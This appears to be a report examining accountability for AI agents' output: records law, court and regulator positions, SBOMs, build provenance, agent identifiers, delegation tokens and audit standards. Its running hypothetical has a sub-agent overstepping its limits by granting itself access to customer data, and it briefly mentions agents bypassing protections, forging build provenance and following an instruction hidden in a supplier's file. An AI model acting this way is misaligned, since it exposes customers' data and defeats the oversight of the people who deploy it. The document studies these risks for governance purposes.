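Under NARA's August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI tool does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on what people do with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or saving it in an official system for official use. A research answer that nobody uses is probably not a record, but a meeting summary that an employee sends to colleagues probably is. An AI-written email falls under the same retention rules as any other email.

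The guidance lists five common uses: research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts and revisions. In all of them a person directs a tool and receives text. The guidance does not cover agents that act without supervision. The closest it comes to their logs is a passage on audit trails, which it describes as logs of queries and results. Retaining an audit trail does not by itself make it a federal record, but it becomes one if, for instance, security staff capture it to investigate an employee.

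This is awkward for overnight runs, because the log may be the only evidence from the time of why the second sub-agent changed the access setting. If the retailer were a federal body, the log might not count as a record until someone suspected a problem, and by then the system could have deleted it. More generally, *Records in Business Systems* (International Council on Archives, 2019) had already noted that data in business software is increasingly the only evidence of a process, although nobody designed the software for that purpose.

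NARA's guidance does allow organisations to decide in advance which records to keep. In its example, an organisation requires staff to keep the prompts they use when searching files for a freedom-of-information request, because it may later have to defend the search. An organisation that runs agents could likewise make it a rule to keep the log of every action that changes a permission or sends a message to an outsider. The retailer could adopt the same rule, although federal records law does not cover it.

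NARA is stricter with its own staff. Its *2025 AI Compliance Plan* (2025) requires human review and validation of everything its approved AI assistant generates. This again imposes a duty on every item, although NARA gave up on having employees classify every email. The requirement may be workable while employees produce one text at a time with an assistant, but they would struggle to keep up with agents that work all night.

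### The deploying organisation answers in law

Courts and regulators have so far mostly agreed with records managers that the organisation answers to outsiders. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

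The decision does not bind other courts, and a chatbot that answers questions is much simpler than an agent, but the reasoning applies easily to the retailer's email. The important record in the case was a screenshot of the conversation, which Moffatt, the customer, had kept.

On October 8, 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, took a similar position on agents. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that their autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, a consultant's guide for ordinary firms, Heaton (2026) explains that the business using an agent is responsible for personal data, and that the company that built the agent mostly is not. If the retailer were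 British, this would matter most for the access setting, which exposed customers' orders to a job that didn't need them.

The ICO has not yet tested its position in a case about agents. Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that it had only made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, after reports of agents bypassing protections and reaching external systems, and had found nobody in breach. It also asked for evidence by November 20 to help it write guidance and a statutory code. Compliance may be difficult even for careful firms. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* explains that users find it harder to specify fully what they want as agents gain more freedom and work in less predictable settings.

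### Whether anyone looks

If the retailer owns every artifact, perhaps no particular person will check them. The engineer may assume that the security team watches access settings, while the security team assumes that whoever starts an agent checks what it did. Political theorists call a version of this the problem of many hands.

Federal record-keeping gives the worry some support. In NARA's 2024 report, 97% of senior officials for records said they ensured that their organisation protected records against improper deletion, alteration or loss. NARA still handled 86 such cases that year, at 47 bodies. It also found that 11% of system owners did not know about their duties for permanent electronic records. These organisations had a clear legal duty, and nearly all had a designated records officer. The figures cannot show whether a signature on each record would have prevented more losses,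 but they show that an organisation can formally accept responsibility while some of the people who run its systems do not know about it.

Records managers reply that the organisation's responsibility was never meant to replace individual duties. ISO expects organisations to assign responsibilities for records, and to authorise and identify the people who create them. The organisation answers to outsiders and holds particular people responsible for particular tasks. Neely likewise advises company boards to name an accountable owner for every agent they deploy.

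The EU's AI Act requires this division of labour for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 26, an organisation that deploys such a system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A coding agent that repairs a price import would probably not count as high-risk.

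The reply is convincing about who could look, but less convincing about whether they will. An organisation has to pay people to look, and how much reason it has to do so depends on what it stands to lose. Air Canada lost about 812 dollars, far less than the cost of having someone read every answer a chatbot gives. Data protection law provides a stronger reason, since fines in the UK can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A retailer facing that risk might well pay a security officer to go through the night's access changes each morning, but it is much less likely to pay anyone to read its agents' emails to suppliers.

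## The case for naming suppliers and components

A retailer that won't pay anyone to read its agents' emails may still let a build tool list the components of every software package, because the list costs almost nothing to produce. The software supply chain specialists who work with such lists mostly want to know who made a faulty component after thousands of companies have built it into their products. They would rather have machines record basic details about everything than ask people to vouch for each item.

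### What an SBOM is for

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, much as a food label lists ingredients. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs. Log4j often came bundled inside other components, so many companies did not know which of their programs contained it. If they had had an SBOM for each program, they could have searched them for Log4j and identified most of the affected programs in minutes.

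The US government had called for such lists that May. Two months later, the US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) set out seven facts that every list should contain. Suppose the retailer packages the import job that its agent rewrote, together with a component from elsewhere that reads spreadsheets. In SPDX, one of the two common formats, a shortened entry might look like this:

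```
PackageSupplier: Organization: Example Retail Ltd
PackageName: price-import
PackageVersion: 3.2.0
ExternalRef: PACKAGE-MANAGER purl pkg:pypi/price-import@3.2.0
Relationship: SPDXRef-price-import DEPENDS_ON SPDXRef-sheet-reader
Creator: Tool: sbom-maker-2.1
Created: 2026-12-02T06:10:00Z
```

The lines follow the order of the seven elements:

- The supplier is the entity that "creates, defines, and identifies" the component.
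- The component name is whatever the supplier calls it.
- The version identifies a particular release, since a fault often affects only some of them.
- Other unique identifiers are standard strings for looking the component up in databases, because two suppliers may use the same name.
- The dependency relationship shows that the import job includes the spreadsheet reader. By following these links, a buyer can find a part buried several levels down.
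- The author of the SBOM data is whoever made the list, in this case a tool. It need not have had anything to do with making the software.
- The timestamp gives the time when the author assembled the list. A list from the day before the overnight run would describe the old import job.

The entry has all seven elements, and it would look exactly the same if the engineer had written the package by hand.

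### What goes in the supplier field

The agent arguably created the import job, but the retailer named it, numbers its versions and decides when to release it, so the retailer is the natural supplier. The company behind the agent's model only provided a tool, much as the maker of a compiler does.

Neither of the two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, requires the supplier to be a person. SPDX's *RDF object model and identifier syntax* lets an entry name either a person or an organisation, and Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* describes the supplier as an organisation. Version 3.0 of SPDX also accepts a software agent, so the retailer could in principle enter the coding agent as the supplier of its own work, although nobody can sue the agent or make it issue a fix. An older version, described in SPDX's *Data Property*, allows the value "NOASSERTION" for cases such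 as an orphaned project from a public website.

On July 29, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner bodies replaced the 2021 list of minimum elements with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which has 17 elements and creates no legal duties. "Supplier Name" is now "Component Producer", because people had disagreed about whether a distributor counted as a supplier. Each component should have only one producer, which for open-source software is the original project or the organisation that maintains it. If nobody can identify the producer, the SBOM should state that the component's provenance is unknown. The new elements include the licence, the tool that generated the SBOM, the SBOM author's signature, and a hash of the component. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone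 alters the file.

Naming one organisation per component gives outsiders somewhere to report a security problem. It helps much less inside the retailer. The entries for the import job and the shared library would both list the retailer as producer, so the library's team could not tell from them whose agent had edited its code.

Agents also make copied code harder to trace. CISA recommends listing code that a developer copies from another project as a separate component, so that the developer hears about flaws in the original. A developer who pastes in a function knows where it came from, but an agent may reproduce a published function from its training data with no record of the source. The SBOM would then attribute the function to the retailer.

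### Signed build provenance

Anyone with a text editor can write an SBOM entry. Three open-source efforts, in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore, let recipients check where a package really came from. In-toto provides a format for signed statements about files. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a statement about a build should contain and how well the build service has to protect it. Sigstore handles the signing. For the import job, they could work together as follows:

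1. A colleague approves the code changes, and the retailer's build service fetches that exact version of the code.
2. The service packages the code and calculates a hash of the finished file.
3. It writes an in-toto statement that links the hash to the code version, the build instructions and the service itself. This is provenance, as in the W3C's PROV model, but for a single build.
4. The service proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The service signs the statement, Sigstore's log records the signature, and the service throws away the key so that nobody can steal it later.
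5. Whoever installs the package recalculates the hash, checks the signature and confirms that the code came from the expected repository.

The signer here is an automated process in the retailer's repository, not a person. A valid signature proves that this process made the statement and that nobody has changed the file since. If the build service is trustworthy, the recipient also knows which version of the code went into the package. The signature does not prove that anyone read the code or that the code is safe. In an attack that became public in December 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into the build process of the software company SolarWinds, and the company's signature on the resulting update was valid.

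SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to forge their provenance. Level 1 requires only a provenance statement. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing key where the build's instructions can't access it. The level 3 requirement matters for coding agents because an agent that can edit the build instructions could otherwise produce a false statement with a genuine signature.

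People can sign in-toto statements too. A project can list the steps each package must go through, such as code review, and specify whose key may sign for each. Software can then reject any package without a reviewer's signature. This combines sign-off with build provenance, but it again requires someone to do the reviewing.

### Bills of materials for AI systems

SPDX and CycloneDX have both added fields for AI. CycloneDX can list a model as a component, with a model card that describes its architecture, training data, performance, intended uses and known limitations. SPDX 3.0 has similar fields, as well as one for whether a system can act without human involvement.

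Governments have started to agree on what these lists should contain. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements in seven groups: the list itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. The elements cover multi-agent systems, and the description of data flows can include how the agents communicate. They also include the producer of the system and of each model. A model can have several producers, since one company may train it and another fine-tune it. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*) that he liked many of the groups but found them "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations.

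A bill of materials for the retailer's coding agent would list its model and software, as would the "agent bill of materials" that some proposals place in an agent's profile. Such a list covers the agent's components but not its output, so the run would leave it unchanged. It would be much more useful if each artifact pointed back to it. If a model version later turned out to write insecure database queries, the retailer could then find everything that version had written. The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag was such a pointer until developers gave up on getting each other to fill it in. A build service could add such pointers automatically.

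### Records that grow with output

The main argument is that machine-made records take almost no human time per artifact. The senior engineer who signs for four colleagues' overnight runs already has less than four minutes for each artifact. If the runs produce ten times as many, or 240 a day, that falls to about 23 seconds. A build service that takes ten seconds to write and sign a record can produce all 240 in 40 minutes of computer time, all equally thorough.

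People could not make these lists by hand. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) found that popular JavaScript projects had 1,143 dependencies on average. At one minute each, listing them would take 19 hours per project. CISA also argues that organisations now use too much software to assess its risks manually.

Supplier and component records also have an advantage over sign-off and ordinary record-keeping because software can check them. It can compare every SBOM with a database of known vulnerabilities each night and alert someone only when it finds a match, whereas a person has to read an agent's log to notice an odd decision.

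This advantage is smaller for the parts that agents write. Databases list flaws already found in published components, so they would probably cover the spreadsheet reader but not the retailer's import job. An SBOM also covers only software, so it would not list the summary report or the supplier email. It might list the access setting, since CISA allows SBOMs to include configuration files that affect security.

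### How complete and accurate SBOMs are

Under the 2021 guidance, recipients were expected to tolerate mistakes. CISA dropped this expectation in its revision, arguing that tools have improved enough for recipients to expect accurate data. Recent studies don't support that claim, especially for data about suppliers.

Bhuiyan and colleagues examined the SBOMs that GitHub generates for 10,000 popular projects in ten programming languages. None named a supplier, so none met the 2021 minimum. Every SBOM included names, identifiers, dependency relationships and timestamps, but only 30% of those for Python projects gave a version for every top-level component.

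*Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) ran three other tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, and again none filled in the supplier. In JavaScript, cdxgen found 99% of the components, Syft 44% and Trivy 33%. Syft and Trivy often leave out components that only developers use, such as testing tools. The standards don't specify whether to include these, so not all of the omissions are errors.

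Tools also produce different results for the same project. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 55,444 SBOMs, collected by running six tools on 3,287 projects in 2024 and again in 2025. On average, two tools agreed on only 8% to 13% of packages in the first round, depending on the language, and on 7% to 9% in the second. Microsoft's tool filled in the supplier for 62% of packages in Python projects, but its accuracy for suppliers was just under 10% when checked against verified data for 100 Python projects. The best tool reached 18%, and the others got none right.

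The supplier field comes closest to naming an owner, but it is usually empty because it is the hardest to fill automatically. Tools copy names and versions from files that every project already has, so those fields are mostly full, but the files rarely include the supplier. The retailer could fix this for its own packages by entering its name once in the tool's settings. For other people's components, an identifier often leads to a web page that lists the maintainers, which is slower but may be enough to report a flaw.

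### What EU law requires of manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes part of this practice mandatory for manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of its duties start on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to draw up an SBOM that covers at least the top-level components, check the third-party components they use, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period of normally at least five years. They will have to give the SBOM to the authorities on request but will not have to publish it.

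The Act set an earlier date, September 11, 2026, for reporting duties. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Breaking the main duties can cost a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Open-source stewards, such as foundations that support software for commercial use, have lighter duties. From December 2027, they must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they help develop the software. They do not face fines. Volunteers who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act.

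For manufacturers, this comes close to full ownership. The law identifies a company, makes it document the product, requires it to correct faults and punishes it if it does not. It makes no difference whether an employee, a volunteer or an agent wrote the faulty code. But the Act would not cover the retailer's import job, because the retailer uses it only internally. It would probably cover a shopping app that the retailer offers to customers. The SBOM is also a weak point. Prado and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could break the rules without noticing because of the tool it chose.

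### How the US dropped supplier attestations

The US government tried asking software suppliers for promises about their development practices as well as lists of components. After the SolarWinds attack, an executive order of May 2021 led the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish secure development practices. Memos from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 2022 and 2023 then told federal agencies to obtain suppliers' statements that they followed these practices, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). CISA wrote a standard form, which the supplier's chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign. The government introduced the process across all agencies in 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB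 Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

The requirement to use the form lasted less than two years. The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into procurement rules, which many in the industry took as a sign that it disliked the form, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On January 23, 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, withdrew both memos. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he called the requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He added that they had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had failed to address insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, and their contracts may include a right to request an SBOM.

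Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disputes that the form was much of a burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner argues that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the standard already, and that it only had to state that it followed the practices, without documenting how. One form also worked for every agency. If each agency now writes its own, suppliers will spend more time on paperwork.

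The form may well have been a burden for small companies and easy for large ones. But if Lipner is right that it took little effort because companies only had to state that they followed the practices, a careful company and a careless one could submit identical forms, and the buyer would learn little from either. A defender could answer that knowingly making a false statement to the US government is a crime, so whoever signed had a good reason to check first. Neither Vought nor Lipner gives any figures on whether suppliers who signed later had fewer security failures, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the form was useless.

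Other critics of the withdrawal worry about incentives. SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* argues that suppliers provide only as much security as buyers demand. Sonatype's *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier* accepts that forms can become mere show and would replace them with evidence that development tools collect continuously. Sonatype sells such tools, but its proposal would remove the weakness in Lipner's defence, because a careless company could not produce the same evidence as a careful one just by signing. However, it would also remove the form's requirement that a named person answer for how a company develops software, which neither an SBOM nor a signed build record replaces.

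## The case for tying each agent to a responsible principal

With sign-off, records management and SBOMs, an organization starts with an artifact and then looks for someone to answer for it. Some researchers propose starting with the agent instead, by giving each one an identifier that others can use to look up facts about it, such as whom it works for. The agent would present this identifier whenever it contacts a person or uses a service. One registration in the evening could then cover everything the retailer's agents did overnight, including the supplier email and the access setting, which nobody signed.

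### What an agent identifier contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea in detail, proposing an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user and one history. The retailer's main agent and its two sub-agents would be three separate instances. A label for the whole product would be too coarse, because copies of the same system behave differently when users give them different instructions or an attacker takes one over. An aircraft's tail number similarly leads to the maintenance history of one plane.

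In the simplest version, the identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. The deployer, meaning the company that runs the AI system for its users, attaches further information or links to it. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with:

- a system card, which describes what the system can do and how it performed in tests;
- a database of past incidents involving the system;
- the identifiers of any instance that created this one, and of any that it created.

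The links between instances would help when agents create sub-agents. In one scenario from the paper, a scammer's agent sets up sub-agents with several deployers to make phone calls, and the police follow the links from one call back to the original agent.

The principal is missing from this list. Chan and colleagues think an identifier should include the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company's AI system connects to critical infrastructure. In other cases, someone with a complaint would go to the deployer, which may be able to look up the user's account in its own records. Later designs are meant to link an agent to its principal more directly.

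Users have little reason to volunteer an identifier for their own agents, so others would have to ask for one. To help investigate fraud, governments could make banks demand identifiers for large transactions. Online services could slow down any agent without an identifier to keep out abusive ones. Businesses might prefer to deal with agents they can trace. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mainly where agents move money or contact people, which would include the retailer's email, and would still let agents without identifiers use services.

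They also admit that the scheme could fail. People may ignore identifiers, lend them to others or run their own agents without a deployer. An attacker who copies an identifier could get an innocent user blamed. The information may also be out of date. When they wrote, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a summary of an earlier paper, Chan presents identifiers as one of three measures, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs, and warns that none reduces risk unless somebody acts on the information.

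### Delegation and impersonation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, added the principal and the principal's permission. Under their scheme, a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. The scheme uses three tokens, which are small pieces of signed data:

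- The user's ID token identifies the person, just as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can include details such as its known limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

Many agents work without anything like this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that agents often impersonate their users. If the retailer's second sub-agent had used the engineer's login, the database's log would show her opening customer data in the middle of the night. A delegation token contains both names, so the log can show that an agent acted and for whom. This does not yet work well for agents that click through websites as a person would, because the website cannot easily tell them from people.

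A delegation token could also settle some legal disputes. Under the law of agency, principals can be bound by acts they never authorised if a reasonable outsider would have believed the acts were authorised. The supplier could therefore argue that the retailer must honour the email, whatever the engineer meant to allow. South and colleagues hope that outsiders will rely less on appearances once they can check an agent's authority. That would protect the retailer from its own agents' mistakes, but the supplier might be worse off if a court thought it should have checked.

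### A delegation chain for the overnight run

Suppose the retailer had used delegation tokens on the night the import job slowed down. The chain might have worked like this:

1. The retailer's identity system confirms who the engineer is and registers the main agent as working for the retailer under her instructions.
2. She signs a grant that lets the agent read the import job's logs, propose changes to its code and run tests on sample data until 7 a.m.
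3. The main agent gives the second sub-agent a narrower grant, which covers only tests on sample data and expires at midnight.
4. The sub-agent decides that it needs real orders. It asks the customer database to give the import job access, and presents both grants with the request.
5. The database checks the signatures back to the engineer and confirms that both grants are still valid. It also checks that the sub-agent's grant does not exceed the main agent's. It then looks for permission to change access settings, finds none and refuses.

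The database requires that the sub-agent's permissions be a subset of the main agent's and include the requested action. Security engineers call this narrowing of permissions "scope attenuation". Here the database blocks the access change overnight because it has no mandate, whereas records managers would have noticed the problem in the morning.

The result depends on how carefully the engineer wrote her grant. If she had given the main agent all her own permissions, including access settings, and it had passed them all to the sub-agent, every check would have succeeded. Her actual instruction was one line about a slow import job, not a list of permissions. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could turn such instructions into precise rules for the user to approve, but they admit that users may miss errors in the translation.

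A narrow grant also has a drawback, because the agent may need something that nobody foresaw. South's OpenID Foundation paper describes a protocol that lets an agent send an approval request to a person's phone and keep working on other tasks. According to the paper, people with dozens of agents will start approving requests by reflex. One instruction to reallocate an advertising budget, for example, could lead to hundreds of actions within seconds. The paper proposes setting limits in advance, such as a maximum budget, and asking a person only about unusual requests.

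Cancelling a grant is also difficult. In one method, the agent asks a central server for each weaker token. The server can refuse further tokens once the engineer withdraws permission, but every request takes time. Newer token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits let an agent add restrictions itself and pass the token on immediately, but the engineer then has no quick way to reach every sub-agent that holds one. The OpenID Foundation paper calls this problem largely unsolved and suggests capping the number of operations a grant allows, which limits the damage from a stolen grant even if the cancellation arrives late.

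The overnight run mostly stayed inside one company, which makes the checks easier. When a chain of agents spans several companies, no production-ready standard lets every service along it trace the authority back to the original person, according to *AI Identity*, an April 2026 survey.

### Registering agents with a third party

In August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, regulators and standards bodies met for a workshop on infrastructure for agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the design that participants produced. It has five parts:

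1. An agent registers with an independent registry and gives the identity of its principal, which must be a legal person such as a human being or a company.
2. The registry issues pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. "Pseudonymous" means that they do not reveal the principal. "Pairwise" normally means that each party the agent deals with sees a different one, so two suppliers could not compare identifiers and discover that they had dealt with the same agent.
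3. The registry also holds an agent profile, which should list the agent's model and other components, its principal, what it may do and who approved that. It can include the agent's general purpose.
4. The other party decides how much to check. It can ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile.
5. A neutral third party can hold the most sensitive data in escrow, and disclose it only under legal process if the agent causes harm.

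Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which reveals little by itself but can be traced to someone responsible. The comparison fits the identifier's traceability better than its privacy protection, because a car shows everyone the same plate.

The tiered checks seem sensible for the retailer's supplier. For an email about date formats, the supplier might check nothing, or only that the identifier exists. If the agent had asked it to send payments to a new bank account, the supplier could check with the registry whether the agent had authority to make that request. It would not need the registry to identify who was responsible, since the email came from the retailer's own address. Registration would be more useful where an agent has no obvious connection to any company, although someone who built an agent for fraud would be unlikely to register it.

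Like an SBOM, the profile names only the company. The retailer would still need an internal system, such as a list of sponsors, to find the right employee.

The workshop's design needs no new law or government body, and Hadfield and colleagues suggest that industry could start with existing standards. But a registry is only useful if it checks who the principals are. The OpenID Foundation paper cites the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, as a warning. To make connections easy, the protocol let any client register, which allowed large numbers of anonymous clients with identifiers that nobody could trace to an accountable developer or organisation.

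### The state of standards

Companies will need common formats before they can check one another's agents. Much of the work on these formats is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to prepare a new working group on auditing agents. In her request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), she argued that existing logs and permission systems each capture part of what happens, but nobody can reliably connect a user's intent, the delegation chain and the resulting actions across organisations. The IETF declined the request on July 6.

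The proposal came back in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The agenda for the AUDIT session set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and draft charter. It ruled out presentations of technical solutions, so the group is still defining the problem.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) have nevertheless drafted a design in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, last revised in September. It is their own proposal and has no formal standing at the IETF. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which contacted an airline's agent, and the user cannot tell which of the three went wrong. Under the draft, the user, the agents and the services would each keep their own records, linked by a shared trace number. For the retailer,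 the four types of record might contain the following.

| Record | Example from the overnight run |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The engineer's one-line instruction |
| Delegation | The main agent's grant to a sub-agent, with its limits and expiry time |
| Authorisation transition | Any permission that someone added, narrowed or withdrew during the night |
| Action | The database's own note that a sub-agent changed the access setting |

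Because Kühlewind and Birkholz do not trust the agent to report on itself, they have services record requests as received and a separate auditing service collect the records. An auditor can then compare what an agent did with what it had permission to do. The draft's samples happen to show what an auditor might find. In one, an agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email, but no other sample shows that the agent had this permission to give. The samples are only illustrations, but an auditor who found the same mismatch in real records would want an explanation.

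The design is meant for use after the event, so it would have proved that the retailer's sub-agent went too far but would not have stopped it. It also cannot help if a service refuses to keep records or all the parties collude.

Other groups are working on identity and permissions. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists an IETF draft on managing AI identities and two unrelated proposals for authorising agents, both called AAuth. The OpenID Foundation paper warns that vendors could each build their own incompatible system, but *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) reports less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper in February 2026 on applying existing identity and permission standards to AI agents.

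### From the agent to its artifacts

Most disputes are about artifacts, and identifying the agent that produced an artifact does not mark the artifact itself. A supplier could check the agent's identifier when an agent's email arrives, but a colleague who receives a forwarded copy a month later may not know that an agent wrote it. The OpenID Foundation paper therefore says that an agent's identity must also be bound to its actions and output.

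The simplest solution is a label, such as a line with the agent's identifier at the bottom of an email. Labels are easy to forget, delete or invent, as the Linux kernel's developers learned from their Assisted-by tag. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The platform that runs the agent could sign each artifact, much as a build service signs a package, and include the agent's identifier and a reference to its grant. Anyone with the artifact could then see which agent produced it and follow the grant towards the principal.

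The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for attaching tamper-evident information about origin to images, videos and other media. Both Chan and colleagues and the OpenID Foundation paper suggest learning from it. A similar system for agents' artifacts would share its main weakness, which is that people can remove a signature even if they cannot fake one. Someone who pastes the summary report into a new document leaves the signature behind. Chan and colleagues also doubt that identifiers in watermarks and metadata would survive users' attempts to remove them.

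The retailer could solve part of this problem by making its code repository reject unsigned changes from agents' accounts, but it could not make the supplier reject unsigned email. Nobody passes the access setting around as a file, so the best evidence for it would be the database's record of who or what changed it.

Even if all this worked, it would provide only some of what ownership requires. The supplier could find the retailer, and the retailer could find the grant and the engineer who signed it. She could cancel the grant to prevent further emails, but she could not recall the first one. The signature also wouldn't help her explain why the agent wanted a different date format.

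### Tracking people through their agents

Many agents work for individuals, so a system that traces agents can also trace people. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Ordinary web tracking might reveal that this person looked at airline websites, while records of the agent's instructions could reveal the medical condition, the budget and the interview. Flanagan worries most that different services could use shared identifiers to connect one person's activities.

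Login providers could learn even more. South and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme could let a provider such as Google or Facebook follow an agent from one service to the next.

Designers have good ways to address the problem of services comparing their records. Pairwise identifiers, which differ for each service, leave the services no shared identifier to match directly. Cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs can let an agent show that it is authorized to read certain medical data without revealing its identity. Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest that a company could replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code whenever a request leaves its systems, and that only the company would keep the key. The supplier would then not learn the engineer's name or how many agents the retailer had used. Chan and colleagues point out, though, that the timing and details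 of an agent's activity can still reveal its user.

None of these methods fully removes the need to trust whoever keeps the list of principals. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal a deployer's list of users, or that an overreaching government could demand it. The escrow that Hadfield and colleagues propose limits access in normal times, but the safety of disclosure under legal process depends on the courts that control it. In a country without independent courts, a registry of everyone's personal agents would be a powerful tool for surveillance.

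Privacy seems to be a strong reason not to require identifiers from every agent. It is a much weaker objection to identifying agents that work for businesses and governments, which usually have to identify themselves to customers and suppliers anyway. A rule could cover those agents and exempt personal ones, except perhaps when they do something as risky as opening a bank account. But even a voluntary system could put pressure on individuals. Chan and colleagues think that if identified agents come to deal mainly with one another, people may have to give up privacy or accept much worse service.

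### A program and its running copies

According to Flanagan, participants at IETF 127 discussed whether OAuth's identifiers refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The difference affects who should answer for a fault. If every copy of the retailer's coding agent misreads dates, the retailer needs to identify the program so that it can contact the developer and check other jobs. If one copy opened the customer database because of an instruction hidden in a supplier's file, the retailer needs to know which copy did it and what it had read.

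The two-part identifier from Chan and colleagues covers both cases in theory, but in practice copies of an agent are harder to track than aircraft. Under their definition, a user who asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. A user can also paste an old session into a new one, and the deployer may not notice the connection. Hadfield and colleagues require identifiers that can follow agents as they split, multiply and merge, whether an agent lasts for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they do not explain how to build them.

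Flanagan points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without identifying who granted it. The retailer's database could have refused the second sub-agent because the sub-agent's grant did not cover access settings, without identifying which copy was asking or the engineer who had started it. The retailer would need that information only afterwards, to find out why the sub-agent had made the request.

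## The case that a named owner becomes a scapegoat or a formality

Suppose a customer complains after learning that the retailer's import job read her orders. With agent identifiers, the retailer can trace the access change to a sub-agent, then to the main agent, then to the engineer. The engineer's manager asks her why the job could see customer data. She was asleep when it happened and knows only what she has since read in the log. Sceptics of named ownership expect most such schemes to lead to conversations like this one.

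Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew, or could have known, that it might happen, and had some control over it.
2. The more autonomous an agent is, the less its owner knows about each artifact and the less control the owner has over it.
3. Recording the owner's name does not give the owner any more knowledge or control.
4. Naming an owner therefore shifts blame onto that person without making outcomes any better.

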